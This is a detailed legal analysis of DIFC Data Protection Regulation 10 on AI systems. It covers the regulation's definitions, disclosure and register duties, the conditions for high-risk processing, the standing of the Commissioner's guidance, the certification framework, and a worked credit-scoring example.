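# What the DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection has published on Regulation 10 and AI

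## The Commissioner, the text of Regulation 10 and the legal weight of guidance

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a financial free zone in Dubai, United Arab Emirates (UAE). It has its own civil and commercial law, courts and data protection regime, which the Commissioner of Data Protection administers and enforces. Regulation 10 of the DIFC's Data Protection Regulations, the regime's rule on artificial intelligence (AI), took effect on 1 September 2023 and covers the processing of personal data by autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The DIFC announced the rule on 7 September. The law firm Clyde & Co counted it among the first provisions in UAE legislation to mention AI (*DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems*, 2023).

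Regulation 10 makes some uses of AI depend on audit and certification requirements that did not exist when it came into force, and it leaves several of its terms undefined. The Commissioner has since been filling these gaps with guidance, FAQs, assessment tools, webinars, a certification framework and a testing programme. None of this material has the same legal standing as the regulation, so a firm working out its obligations has to start with the regulation's text.

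### A separate jurisdiction and its regulator

The DIFC has its own law because a 2004 federal statute exempts financial free zones from the UAE's civil and commercial legislation and lets their authorities legislate on most matters outside criminal law. According to the DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection's *Overview of DIFC Data Protection Law and Regulations*, dated July 2024, the DIFC Courts fill gaps in this law by working through a "waterfall" of sources, starting with DIFC law and ending with the law of England and Wales.

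The DIFC's first data protection law dates from 2004 and its second from 2007, the year the Commissioner's office opened. The current one, the *Data Protection Law* (2020), or DP Law 2020, took effect on 1 July 2020. Its main terms are the same as those in EU and UK data protection law. A controller determines why and how to process personal data, a processor does so on a controller's behalf, and the data subject is the person the data is about.

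Under DP Law 2020, the President of the DIFC appoints the Commissioner for a renewable term of up to five years, after consulting the board of the DIFC Authority, which administers the zone. The Commissioner can audit and inspect firms, issue directions, impose fines and take cases to court. Article 46(5) requires him to act independently and take instructions from no one.

The DIFC's undated *Commissioner of Data Protection* page names Jacques Visser as Commissioner. The press release for the DIFC's June 2026 consultation on its data protection regulations, republished by Mid-East.Info as *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), quotes him as Chief Legal Officer of the DIFC Authority. The address for comments in Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026) gives him the same title. The evidence that he is still Commissioner is weaker than the evidence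 for his post at the Authority, because it comes from an undated page.

The articles on appointment and removal do not bar one person from holding both posts. But the combination fits poorly with the duty of independence, because the Authority is a controller that the Commissioner supervises, and its board makes the regulations he enforces and draws up his budget for the President to approve.

### Four definitions

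The DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) set out Regulation 10 with twelve explanatory footnotes. The rule opens by defining a System and three kinds of person who deal with one.

A System is any machine-based system that works autonomously or semi-autonomously, can process personal data and can generate output from that processing. Humans, the system itself or both may define the purposes of the processing. The notes trace this wording to OECD guidelines and the EU AI Act, which was then a draft. They also exclude software that has no autonomy and that humans control deterministically. The definition would therefore cover a chatbot that drafts replies from a client's file, but not a payroll program that applies fixed formulas.

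The Deployer is the person under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit a System runs. Anyone who benefits from its operation, or from "any output generated by the System", is also a Deployer, even if that person doesn't host it, supervise it or have any say in its purposes. This is much wider than "controller" because, the notes explain, perhaps nobody strictly determines the purposes of a system that acts on its own. They compare the System to an employee, for whose actions the employer answers. But the definition has no obvious limit. Read literally, it covers a fund manager that buys a report on company directors that another firm produced with its own AI, because the fund manager benefits from the output.

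A Provider develops a System, or has one developed, to make it available to others. An Operator is a Provider that also runs or supervises a System for a Deployer and at the Deployer's direction. Regulation 10.3.4 treats the Deployer as a controller and the Operator as a processor, so each has the duties that DP Law 2020 sets for that role.

A Provider that sells a System and has no further part in it gets neither label, although the prohibitions described below apply to anyone who provides or offers a System for commercial use. A company that only runs a System somebody else built is not an Operator, because only a Provider can be one, but it would presumably still be an ordinary processor.

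### Notice, evidence and the register

Whenever a System uses personal data, or learns from it, the Deployer or Operator must follow the general principles in Article 9 of DP Law 2020, such as lawfulness, fairness, accuracy and security. Further duties arise where someone uses an application or website service that employs a System to process personal data. On first use or access, the Deployer or Operator must alert users in clear and explicit terms to any processing that humans do not initiate, control or direct, and must indicate how the System affects the exercise of individual rights. The notice must also describe:

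- the human-defined purposes of the processing;
- the human-defined principles and limits within which the System can set further purposes for itself;
- the output, and how the organisation uses it;
- the principles behind the System's design, including built-in safeguards;
- the codes, certifications or principles that the developers followed, for instance those of the OECD, UNESCO, the US standards institute NIST or the UAE's financial regulators.

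Regulation 10 does not divide these tasks between Deployer and Operator, so the two have to settle the matter by contract. It is also unclear who gets the notice, because the text refers to "users", while the accompanying note refers to the individuals whose data the System processes and their chance to object. If a bank gives its staff an AI tool for reviewing customer files, the users are the staff, but the individuals at risk are the customers. The customers would have to rely on the general duties to provide information in Articles 29 and 30 of DP Law 2020.

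A second group of duties arises only when someone asks.

| Who may ask | What the Deployer or Operator must produce |
|---|---|
| Any affected party | Evidence that the System meets any audit or certification requirements the Commissioner has set |
| Any affected party | Evidence of an algorithm that makes the System seek human intervention when processing may have an unfair or discriminatory impact, with an assessment of the risk of unjust bias or high-risk processing |
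| Any relevant party | Evidence of an algorithm that does the same when government authorities must have access to the data in criminal matters, with a risk assessment |
| Any relevant party | Evidence of an algorithm that does the same when processing may breach Regulation 9, on digital marketing, cookies and similar services, with a risk assessment |
| Any relevant party | A register of the System's uses |
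| The Commissioner | Any other information that demonstrates compliance |

The register must cover the use cases and why they are necessary and proportionate, whether the System serves solely to make automated decisions, and how individuals can access their information. It must also state which third parties and authorities process the data and on what lawful basis, the contractual obligations of the other parties involved, where recipients are located, and the safeguards for sending data there.

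A duty to show an algorithm that calls in a human presupposes that the System has one, so these apparent disclosure rules are in effect design requirements. The Deployer or Operator may redact or summarise the evidence as far as necessary to protect intellectual property or comply with other laws, but the Commissioner can demand the full version, and the permission to redact does not extend to the register. Regulation 10 does not define an "affected" or a "relevant" party, and Regulation 1.1.3 gives uncapitalised expressions their natural meaning. A rejected loan applicant is surely an affected party, but it is unclear whether a competitor or a journalist could be a relevant one.

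### Design concepts and the limit on purposes

Regulation 10.3.1 lists five concepts that must guide the design of any System that may affect an individual, for better or worse. The System should be ethical, meaning that its decisions and the history of its data are free of bias or that any bias has been mitigated. It should be fair, treating people equally regardless of race, gender and similar factors. It must be transparent, so that its processing can be explained in non-technical terms with supporting evidence. It must also be secure, so that personal data stay confidential, and accountable, with mechanisms such as internal controls or regular outside audits.

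The opening line makes all five design rules mandatory, but the entries on ethics and fairness use "should" and the other three use "must". Although the rules concern design, according to a note they are deliberately aimed at Deployers and Operators, the businesses that individuals deal with. The theory is that these businesses will buy only from developers willing to promise compliance in the contract.

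Under Regulation 10.3.2, nobody may use or offer a System commercially to process personal data, or benefit from its output, unless its design follows the five concepts and it meets any applicable audit and certification requirements. The System must also be capable of processing data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved, or that it has set for itself based solely on human-defined principles and within human-defined constraints.

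The notes set a stricter standard than the regulation, calling for an "exhaustive set of detailed principles" that humans have "hard coded" into the System and that it cannot change. That description suits a rule-based program better than a language model, whose behaviour comes largely from training and plain-language instructions. The regulation does not require hard coding, so a firm whose model works within written policies and access controls can fairly argue that it complies with the binding text.

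### The four conditions for high-risk use

The strictest provision is Regulation 10.3.3. It prohibits the commercial use or supply of a System for certain High Risk Processing Activities unless:

1. the Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for Systems in such use;
2. the System complies with all of them;
3. the System processes personal data solely for human-defined or human-approved purposes; and
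4. the Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO), with much the same competencies, status and tasks as a Data Protection Officer (DPO), who independently oversees an organisation's data protection.

All of the conditions must be met, because the official text joins them with "and". The plain-text copy in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, does the same. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026), a law firm's summary from January of that year, mistakenly joins them with "or" and omits the requirement that the System comply with whatever the Commissioner has established. Its version would let a company use an uncertified System as long as it appointed an ASO. Under the official text, appointing an ASO is never enough by itself, and a System that sets its own purposes cannot qualify, however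 tight its constraints.

Because one condition depends on the Commissioner and not on the firm, the provision worked as a ban from its first day. A note confirms that the drafters intended nobody to use a System for High Risk Processing Activities until the Commissioner had issued the requirements.

DP Law 2020 defines High Risk Processing Activities in Schedule 1. Any one of four situations is enough:

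- (a) the processing includes the adoption of new or different technologies or methods, and this materially increases the risk to individuals' security or rights or makes it harder for them to exercise their rights;
- (b) the organisation will process a considerable amount of personal data, staff and contractor data included, and high risk to individuals is likely, for example because the data are sensitive or because of threats to their security, integrity or privacy;
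- (c) the processing will involve systematic and extensive evaluation of people's personal aspects by automated means, including profiling, as the basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- (d) the organisation will process a material amount of special category data, which covers information about someone's health, sex life, criminal record or membership of a trade union, about their race, ethnicity or communal background, and about their political views and ties or their religion or philosophy, as well as genetic data and any biometric data that serve to identify a person uniquely.

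This wording comes from the March 2022 version of the law. The DIFC amended DP Law 2020 in July 2025. Hadef & Partners' *An Analysis of Adopted Amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law* reports changes to territorial scope, individuals' right to sue, data sharing and fines, but none to this definition.

Regulation 10.3.3 refers only to sub-clause (a), a detail that Mayer Brown's summary also omits. An insurer that has scored customers with the same semi-autonomous model for a decade may well meet (c) without meeting (a). It would still need a DPO and an impact assessment under DP Law 2020, but under the literal text of Regulation 10 it would not need a certified high-risk System or an ASO. The note on this provision refers to High Risk Processing Activities generally, which suggests that the drafters had all four situations in mind. The difference may not matter much for most newly adopted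 AI, since the technology is new and the remaining question is whether it materially increases risk. The law does not specify whether "new" means new to the firm or new to the market, and it sets no numerical thresholds for "considerable" or "material".

### Where guidance ranks

DP Law 2020 sets out a ranking of legal sources. The law, which the Ruler of Dubai makes, comes first, followed by the regulations of the DIFC Authority's board, which Schedule 1 describes as binding. Guidance, which includes the Commissioner's guidance and the board's standards and codes of practice, is "indicative and non-binding". Firms must comply with a standard or code only if the board incorporates it into the regulations by reference.

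Draft regulations normally go out for public comment for at least 30 days before the board decides on them. Guidance needs no such consultation, and Article 46(3)(j) requires the Commissioner only to advise the board of it. (The Commissioner's overview describes guidance as going to the board for approval, which the law does not require.) The Commissioner can therefore issue and change guidance quickly, but failing to follow it is not in itself a contravention, whereas breaking Regulation 10 is.

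The legal weight of the notes printed inside the regulations is less clear. Each is labelled "Guidance", and nothing in DP Law 2020 gives them more weight than other guidance. They are best read as non-binding but unusually good evidence of what the drafters intended, since they are in the same document as the rule. This matters where a note goes further than the text. Under the note that goes furthest, using a System that resembles an identifiable person in appearance or behaviour, even by accident, counts as processing that person's data, whether or not the System handles any other personal data. Mayer Brown attributes this to Regulation 10 itself, but it appears in a footnote, and a court would have to decide whether the definition of personal data in DP Law 2020 extends that far.

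According to the notes, the Commissioner is expected to set the certification requirements in "future guidance". Guidance is not binding on its own, but Regulations 10.3.2 and 10.3.3 oblige firms to meet the requirements he establishes, so those requirements would bind them. Article 50 of DP Law 2020, however, makes participation in certification schemes voluntary. One way to reconcile the two is to read Article 50 as applying to certificates for controllers and processors, and Regulation 10 as applying to Systems. A firm could still argue against compulsory certification because the law outranks the regulations.

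The FAQs carry the least weight in practice. The DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* open with a disclaimer that the information does not "have the force of law" and is not legal advice, and that the Commissioner does not warrant its accuracy or completeness. An undated copy of the FAQs defines processing "in the DIFC" by the physical location of the equipment or staff, and excludes occasional processing by outside firms. Both points came from Article 6 of DP Law 2020, which also determines who is subject to Regulation 10. DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025) records that the July 2025 amendments deleted the location test. Hadef & Partners add that the amendments also removed the exception for occasional processing, so a single contract may now bring a foreign vendor within the law. The changes took effect on 15 July 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces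 enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation*. A foreign AI supplier that relied on the old FAQ could wrongly conclude that it was exempt.

### UK guidance where the Commissioner is silent

Where the Commissioner has given no guidance on a topic, "regardless of how specific", the same FAQs refer readers to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on the ground that DP Law 2020 draws largely on the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). They state that ICO guidance on "most relevant topics would apply". The FAQs have no legal force, so they cannot give any to ICO guidance. They do strongly suggest how the Commissioner would approach a question, and a firm that had followed ICO guidance in good faith could reasonably raise that in an investigation.

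It would help less in court, where a judge would apply the law and the regulations and could treat both the Commissioner's guidance and the ICO's as persuasive at most. DLA Piper reports that, since the 2025 amendments, individuals can sue a controller or processor without first complaining to the Commissioner.

How useful the ICO's guidance on AI is depends on which part of DIFC law a question concerns. The ICO's answer will usually carry over where DP Law 2020 has close British counterparts (the Commissioner's overview calls the DIFC's articles on objection, portability and automated decisions almost verbatim copies). Examples include whether a firm's legitimate interests are a sufficient legal basis for training a model on client emails, or a customer's objection to a fully automated refusal of credit.

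Questions about Deployers, Operators, self-defined purposes or the ASO are different because the UK GDPR has none of these concepts. The notes cite the draft EU AI Act and draft Chinese rules on generative AI as models for the meaning of "Deployer", so those drafts are a better guide to the intended meaning than British guidance, which could mislead. Under the UK GDPR, a company that benefits from an AI system's output but has no say in the purposes or means of the processing is not a controller, whereas Regulation 10.3.4 treats it as one even if the Commissioner has published nothing on the point.

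## The first guidance and FAQs, 2023 to mid-2024

The DIFC announced Regulation 10 on 7 September 2023, six days after it came into force. In the press release, *Regulation 10 on Personal Data Processed Through Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2023), the DIFC promised guidance "in due course". It also expected to test particular uses of AI through consultation, inspection or supervision. The Commissioner's office was also considering a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which developers and users of AI would try out systems alongside regulators and non-governmental organisations.

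None of this changed a firm's duties in the meantime. The press release set no entry conditions for the sandbox and offered participants no relief from the rule. Inspections could reach only some of the firms concerned. In July 2024 the DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection put the number of inspections at about 100 a year, "as time and schedules permit", in a zone with more than 900 registered fintech and innovation firms.

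Businesses had some warning, because the DIFC had consulted on amending its data protection regulations in April 2023. Its *Consultation Paper No. 2 of 2023* (2023) addressed anyone doing business in the zone, and in particular data protection officers, office landlords, technology developers, marketing professionals and their legal advisers. It did not specifically mention companies that buy AI, although they ended up with most of the duties as Deployers.

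### What the notes added

The twelve notes printed inside the regulations were the first guidance firms had. In one of them, the DIFC anticipates that the definition of personal data "could be broadly interpreted" to include identifying virtual personas, or similar virtual criteria that identify an individual. Clyde & Co gives the example of personas created for the metaverse.

The note probably extends the law less than it seems to. According to DLA Piper, personal data is any data referring to a living person who is identifiable, directly or indirectly, including through an online identifier. A customer's avatar in a bank's virtual branch would already meet that definition if the bank could trace it to the customer, but an invented character with no real person behind it would not. If the character happened to resemble a real person, the separate and much more firmly worded note on resemblance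 would apply instead.

Another note describes the whole scheme as a "permissive certification-based regime", under which firms need no licence or registration from the Commissioner to use a System. This was accurate from the start for ordinary Systems, since no certification requirements existed yet and a firm that met the design and purpose rules could use them. But the lack of certification requirements amounted to a ban on high-risk Systems.

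The notes also compare a System to an employee when they discuss supervision. They say a Deployer should keep the System within limits set by humans, much as it would train staff to follow its privacy policies. They don't specify how often the Deployer should check the System or what records it should keep.

### The separate guidance and FAQs

By mid-June 2024 the Commissioner's office had published separate guidance and FAQs on Regulation 10. The DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024) directs readers to the Commissioner's guidance page, where both were under the heading "Lawful Processing". The form was due by 17 June at the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities.

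Searches did not find the documents, and the accounts that mention them neither quote the answers nor give dates or version numbers. It is therefore unclear what the individual answers are or whether the Commissioner has revised them. The Riffle, a newsletter, also lists FAQs and general guidance among the Commissioner's resources on Regulation 10, but it is weak evidence of what they contain.

The most useful secondary account is *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance consultancy Waystone. It refers readers to the Commissioner's "helpful guidance" and puts a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to individuals, first in its list of requirements. It advises firms to start on compliance when they first conceive of an AI system, or before they acquire one. This is sensible, since a buyer has more power to demand evidence from a vendor before signing.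 But the guide is undated and mixes Waystone's advice with the rules, so it can't show what the Commissioner's FAQs contained in 2024.

The separate guidance evidently left some questions about high-risk use unanswered. In January 2026, more than two years after the DIFC's original promise, Mayer Brown still expected the Commissioner to issue further guidance on deploying high-risk AI systems "in due course".

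### "Plug and play" principles

The award application also contains a fuller explanation of the policy. Lori Baker, the DIFC's Director of Data Protection, completed the application. She drove the drafting of the rule, according to *Lori Baker, CIPP/E, CIPT, FIP*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The application is therefore good evidence of what the drafters wanted, though it was a bid for a prize and has no legal force.

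Baker described Regulation 10 as a "plug and play" environment. Governments and international organisations were writing their own AI principles, and the DIFC did not want to add a rival set. A developer could build on any existing template or framework, "within reason" and subject to consultation if the Commissioner asked for it. For instance, a company that had designed its product around the framework from NIST, the US standards institute, could keep that framework when it entered the DIFC and would name it in the notice to users.

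The regulation is less clear. It lists bodies whose codes the notice "may include", then adds other codes that the Commissioner "may designate from time to time". The words "may include" support Baker's open reading, but the power to designate codes would have little purpose if any reasonable code already qualified. A developer that relies on an unlisted code, such as one from its own trade association, would be safer asking the Commissioner first.

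A firm that chooses a framework must still comply with the rest of Regulation 10, including the five design concepts and any certification requirements. The claim in the notice must also be true. The 2023 amendments strengthened the Commissioner's powers over unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *DIFC Addresses Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Data Processing Through New Amendments* lists misleading notices and false claims of adherence to law as examples. A firm that named the NIST framework without following it would therefore also risk enforcement for unfair or deceptive practices.

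Baker also explained Article 29(1)(h)(ix) of DP Law 2020, which had had "limited exposure" until Regulation 10 put it to use. It applies where a technology does not let people exercise their data protection rights, for example because a company can't remove one person's data from a trained model. The company must then give sufficient notice of this and, in Baker's account, satisfy itself that people understand the impact. A sentence in a long privacy policy would hardly meet that standard.

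The second concerns timing. A Deployer, Operator or Provider that acts as a controller must assess whether its processing is high-risk before the System "has a chance to see the light of day". If it is, the firm must take appropriate steps to:

- control the processing environment, locally and internationally;
- apply additional safety measures;
- appoint an ASO;
- assess the continuing risks.

The list omits certification, which Regulation 10.3.3 requires. Elsewhere in the application, Baker said that a new advisory committee was helping to establish the certification process, and mentioned plans for an "accelerator" to review Systems. A firm that had taken all four steps in June 2024 would still not have met the conditions for the uses that Regulation 10.3.3 covers.

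### The July 2024 overview

The Commissioner's *Overview of DIFC Data Protection Law and Regulations*, dated 10 July 2024, adds almost nothing on AI. The executive summary mentions Regulation 10 as a sign that the DIFC's management shares Dubai's vision of a "responsible and technologically enabled society". The chapters on individual rights and controllers' duties don't mention it.

The document's purpose explains the omission. It compares DIFC law with international standards, principle by principle, to show foreign regulators that personal data is safe in the zone. One entry matters for AI because the DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection places Article 29(1)(h)(ix) under purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation should use data only for a specific purpose and compatible ones. Information about the technology therefore also helps people judge whether a company is using their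 data for a new purpose.

### General tools that bear on AI

Firms could also use the Commissioner's general resources. In July 2025 the DIFC's *Tools & Templates* offered 13 online assessments, none of them named for AI. Each takes the user through simple questions and then gives guidance on what to do next. The results have no legal force. Seven of the tools are particularly relevant to a firm adopting AI:

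| Assessment tool | Use for a firm adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Whether DP Law 2020 covers the firm or its vendor |
| High-risk processing | Whether the use triggers extra duties |
| Data protection officers | Whether the firm needs a DPO |
| Impact assessments | How to analyse the risks to individuals |
| Controller and processor obligations | What the contract with a vendor must contain |
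| Privacy notices | What to tell the people whose data the System processes |
| Marketing and electronic communications | Whether AI-driven messages comply with Regulation 9 |

The other six cover notifying the Commissioner, data exports, due diligence on recipients abroad, government requests for data, individuals' requests and data breaches.

The high-risk tool does not fully cover Regulation 10. It relates to Article 16 of DP Law 2020, on appointing a DPO, for which any of the four kinds of high-risk processing is enough. Regulation 10.3.3 refers to only one of them, so a firm needs to know which kind it is engaged in. The page's eight templates include a DPO job description, an impact assessment and a record of processing activities, but no ASO job description, notice for users of a System or register of a System's uses. A firm could adapt the general templates, but would have to add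 the Regulation 10 items itself.

The Ethical Data Management Risk Index (EDMRI) rates the risk of sending personal data to other countries, though its name suggests AI ethics. The DIFC rates the UAE outside the free zone as medium risk and explains that the rating concerns the risk of a data importer "lawfully or unlawfully" processing personal data there. A companion tool, EDMRI+, covers due diligence on transfers. Neither tool can show whether a model is biased or whether its output is explainable.

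The data export rules matter when a vendor hosts an AI system abroad. The 2023 regulations list California, Singapore and the UK among the places with adequate protection, but not India. A firm whose vendor processes data in India would need a safeguard such as the standard contractual clauses in the DIFC's *Data Export & Sharing*, which draw on the European and British versions. The Commissioner has also published suggested clauses for Article 24 agreements. These serve a different purpose from the export clauses, so a firm may need both.

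The Commissioner's main web page also listed two general webinars in February 2026, an introduction to DP Law 2020 and a session on FAQs. The DIFC gave Regulation 10 a separate sub-menu on the same page, which may explain why a copy of the general FAQs stored that month covers the basics, accountability and individual rights without mentioning Regulation 10. In one answer, the DIFC says a controller must notify the Commissioner if it changes how it processes data during the year. This is still important for AI because moving from human decisions to a model would seem to be such a change.

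### A lender buys a credit-scoring model

To test the published material on a concrete case, suppose a lender incorporated in the DIFC buys a model that a software vendor has trained on past loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the likelihood of default, and the lender uses that estimate to approve or refuse loans.

The model is probably a System. It is machine-based, processes personal data and produces an output, so only its autonomy is in doubt. A scorecard on which a credit committee has fixed every weight is excluded as software that humans control deterministically. A model that has learned its weights from data is harder to exclude because no human chose them, even if the vendor then freezes the model so that the same application always gets the same score. Clyde & Co reads the definition as including predictive AI and machine learning.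 The case for treating the model as a System is even stronger if it continues to learn from new loans.

The general FAQs state that a legal entity does not have personal data. Regulation 10 would therefore not apply if the lender scored companies on their accounts alone, but it would become relevant if the model also used data about directors or personal guarantors.

The lender is the Deployer, because the model runs under its authority and for its benefit. The vendor's role depends on what it does after the sale:

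| Arrangement | Deployer | Operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor runs the model and sends the lender scores | Lender | Vendor | Vendor |
| The vendor hands over the model and the lender runs it | Lender | None | Vendor |
| The vendor hands over the model and a cloud company runs it | Lender | None | Vendor |
| The lender builds and runs its own model | Lender | None | None |

Waystone would label the vendor an Operator whenever it supplies an AI system to another firm. Clyde & Co similarly describes Operators as service providers that develop Systems on a Deployer's instructions. Both descriptions are too broad, because a vendor that delivers the software and has no further involvement is only a Provider and does not have an Operator's duties. The lender should therefore settle the vendor's role before signing. If the vendor will only be a Provider, the lender would need a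 contractual right to the technical evidence that applicants may request.

The scoring is almost certainly high-risk under DP Law 2020 because it meets sub-clause (c) of the definition, which covers automated evaluation used as the basis for significant decisions. Clifford Chance (2020) gives the example of online recruitment tools that work without human intervention. But the law requires only the evaluation to be automated, so having a loan officer sign off on the scores would not necessarily take the lender outside sub-clause (c).

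Whether sub-clause (b) applies depends on how much data the lender processes and how sensitive it is. Clifford Chance reports that the Commissioner's early list of high-risk activities mentioned employers with large payrolls, which suggests that ordinary financial data can count if there is enough of it. Sub-clause (d) is less likely to apply, unless the lender collects a material amount of special category data, such as criminal records for fraud checks.

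That leaves sub-clause (a), on new or different technologies or methods. If the lender is replacing human underwriters with the model, it is adopting a new method. It must then ask whether the change materially increases the risk to applicants' rights, or makes those rights harder to exercise. An applicant would find it harder to challenge a score that combines hundreds of variables than an underwriter's mistake about her salary. Unless the vendor can provide usable explanations, sub-clause (a) probably applies.

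The lender therefore needs a DPO and an impact assessment, and Regulation 10.3.3 prohibits it from using the model until it meets all four conditions described earlier. In mid-2024 it could not have met them while the certification requirements were still being developed. A refused applicant can also complain about the refusal itself, since Regulation 10.3.5 allows complaints about the result of a System's processing. According to the general FAQs, the Commissioner's office closes most investigations within six months.

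### How far the high-risk ban reaches

If the lender has used the same model since 2015 without significant changes, it meets sub-clause (c) but probably not (a), like the insurer with the decade-old model. Whether the lender needs certification and an ASO then depends on whether Regulation 10.3.3 covers all high-risk processing or only the part it names.

The wider reading has considerable support besides the note on Regulation 10.3.3. In the award application, Baker described certification as applying to Systems engaged in High Risk Processing Activities "as per the DIFC DP Law", without singling out new technology. Baker's IAPP profile refers to a scheme "required to permit high risk processing using such systems". Waystone also applies the extra duties to high-risk processing generally. The wider reading also makes practical sense, because an applicant wrongly refused by a model suffers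 the same harm whether the model is new or ten years old.

The text supports the narrower reading, because the wider one gives the reference to sub-clause (a) no effect. The drafters could have referred to high-risk processing without restriction, as they did in Regulation 10.2.2(d), which requires an assessment of the risk of "High Risk Processing". They may also have wanted to reserve certification for technologies with less familiar risks, since DP Law 2020 already requires a DPO and an impact assessment for established forms of profiling. Clyde & Co's account fits this reading, as it mentions only new technology before describing the ban.

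The narrow reading is better. Clyde & Co notes that breaches of Regulation 10 can lead to fines, so a court would have good reason not to let a non-binding note extend the ban beyond its words. The sentence does contain a drafting error, a missing preposition in "set out the Defined Term", but that is poor evidence that the drafters also chose the wrong sub-clause.

A lender that relies on the narrow reading would still have to follow the general rules on design, purposes and notice. It would avoid only high-risk certification, the ASO and the stricter limit on self-defined purposes. It should keep dated records of the model and every change to it. Retraining on social media data, for example, or switching to a different kind of model could count as adopting a "different" method. If it did, and the change materially increased the risk to applicants, the ban would apply under either reading.

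## Certification, the Accelerator and the Autonomous Systems Officer, mid-2024 to 2025

The Commissioner published the missing certification requirements in September 2024, a year after Regulation 10 took effect. A lender whose credit model came under the high-risk ban still couldn't get a certificate until the Commissioner had approved someone to issue one. The Commissioner probably didn't approve the first outside firm until 2025.

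### The Advisory Committee

Before the requirements came out, the Commissioner had an Advisory Committee of outside experts. In the DIFC's June 2024 award application, Baker said the committee's purpose was to recommend improvements to Regulation 10 and the guidance on it. The committee was also working on a governance framework and on the process for accrediting certifiers and certifying high-risk Systems, and it would help write the ASO's "job description".

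Baker described the members as experts "from all fields", but she named only privacy organisations: other authorities from the Global Privacy Assembly, two think tanks (the Centre for Information Policy Leadership and the Future of Privacy Forum), and the IAPP. Certifying a credit model also requires people who can test software for bias, and she did not mention any on the committee.

Neither a charter for the committee nor a full list of its members appears to be public, so it is unclear who appoints the members, whether they must declare business interests and whether the Commissioner has to respond to their advice. Baker expected the committee to "set a high bar" for the Commissioner's own accountability, but outsiders can't judge whether it did without seeing its recommendations. Independent advice was particularly valuable because, according to the IAPP, Baker had driven the drafting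 of the rule and was also to lead the creation of the certification scheme.

### From accreditation to a certificate

The Commissioner called his requirements the *Accreditation and Certification Framework for Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024* (2024) gives the month of publication and describes the framework's two parts. Part 1 covers the approval of certifiers and Part 2 the certification of Systems. Together they create a procedure with four steps:

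1. An organisation that wants to certify Systems applies to the Commissioner to become an Accredited Certification Body.
2. The Commissioner assesses it against the accreditation criteria in Part 1.
3. A firm with a System for high-risk processing applies to an accredited body, which assesses the System under Part 2.
4. If the System meets the requirements, the body certifies it.

The Commissioner therefore doesn't have to examine every System himself. That suits an office with limited time for inspections, but the reliability of each certificate then depends on the body that issued it.

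A firm needs the framework itself to see the detailed tests. GCC LexAI's database entry, *DIFC Regulation 10*, is an AI-generated summary, so it is useful only as a guide to what to look for. It lists tests of a certifier's independence and expertise, rules on how certifiers handle complaints and disputes, and, for Systems, audit criteria and a set of "Systems Certification Program Requirements". It gives no thresholds, such as how much bias a model may show before it fails, which a lender would want to know before paying for an assessment.

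Waystone reports that the framework is aimed at firms that use, operate, provide or offer Systems for high-risk processing. Both a vendor and its customers should therefore be able to apply. This matters to the lender in the earlier example, because the vendor knows how it trained the credit model and the lender may not. If the vendor won't apply, the lender needs a contract that gives it or the certifier access to the technical evidence.

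Waystone's guide to AI regulation in the DIFC lists an internal governance framework for AI among the certification requirements, along with other organisational and technical measures. Malik (2026), in *DIFC Regulation 10*, a blog post for the compliance software company Vanta, advises firms to appoint an ASO before certification begins. Malik adds that certifiers will expect the register of Systems and the documents explaining them to be ready as evidence.

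Much of the remaining file follows from Regulation 10. The lender would presumably have to show:

- the purposes that humans have approved for the model, and what stops it from pursuing others;
- how the model tells staff that a decision may be discriminatory and needs human attention;
- tests for unjust bias, such as a comparison of refusal rates between men and women with similar finances;
- an explanation of a refusal that an applicant without technical training could follow.

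Waystone also reports that the Commissioner's guidance and FAQs on Regulation 10 changed when the framework came out. A firm that saved copies before September 2024 should replace them.

### A certificate for a System

A certificate covers one System, not the company that owns it. The Riffle's *DIFC Data Protection Regulation 10*, which draws on a briefing by the consultancy 10 Leaves, calls certification "system-specific, not entity-specific". This follows from the regulation, which requires the System itself to comply. A bank with separate models to grant loans, screen job applicants and monitor staff would need three certificates if the ban applied to all of them.

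Malik notes that ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard, certifies an organisation's whole system for managing AI rather than individual models. A vendor with that certificate may have good records and controls, which would make an assessment under Regulation 10 easier, but it would not have a certified System. The EU AI Act lets companies carry out the conformity assessment themselves for some high-risk systems, whereas only an accredited body can issue a certificate under the DIFC scheme.

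DIFC certification is also different from the Dubai AI Seal, which the Dubai Government created to help buyers find reliable AI companies. *United Arab Emirates*, an article on the Seal by the law firm Baker McKenzie, treats both schemes as ways of "verifying service providers". That description fits the Seal, but a buyer could learn nothing about a vendor's other products from a DIFC certificate.

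Certifying Systems rather than companies makes sense because a careful company can still build a discriminatory model. But it is hard to decide where one System ends and another begins. Suppose a vendor sells a certified credit model to five lenders, and one of them adds data on applicants' spending and refuses anyone below a much higher score. The software is largely the same, but its effects on applicants could be very different. It is unclear from the public accounts of the framework whether the vendor's certificate would cover that lender's version.

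Updates raise the same problem. If every small correction to the code ended a certificate, firms would have a reason to put off fixing errors, but if the certificate stayed valid after any change, a vendor could replace the tested model and keep it. A sensible contract would require the vendor to report every change to the model or its training data, and to ask the certifier whether a significant change needs a new assessment.

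### Who could issue certificates

Firms had very few certifiers to choose from. Pinsent Masons' invitation to a webinar on 26 November, *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025), described White Label Consultancy as "currently the only external DIFC-approved Accredited Certification Body". In September 2026 Malik named another accredited body, Middle East Privacy.

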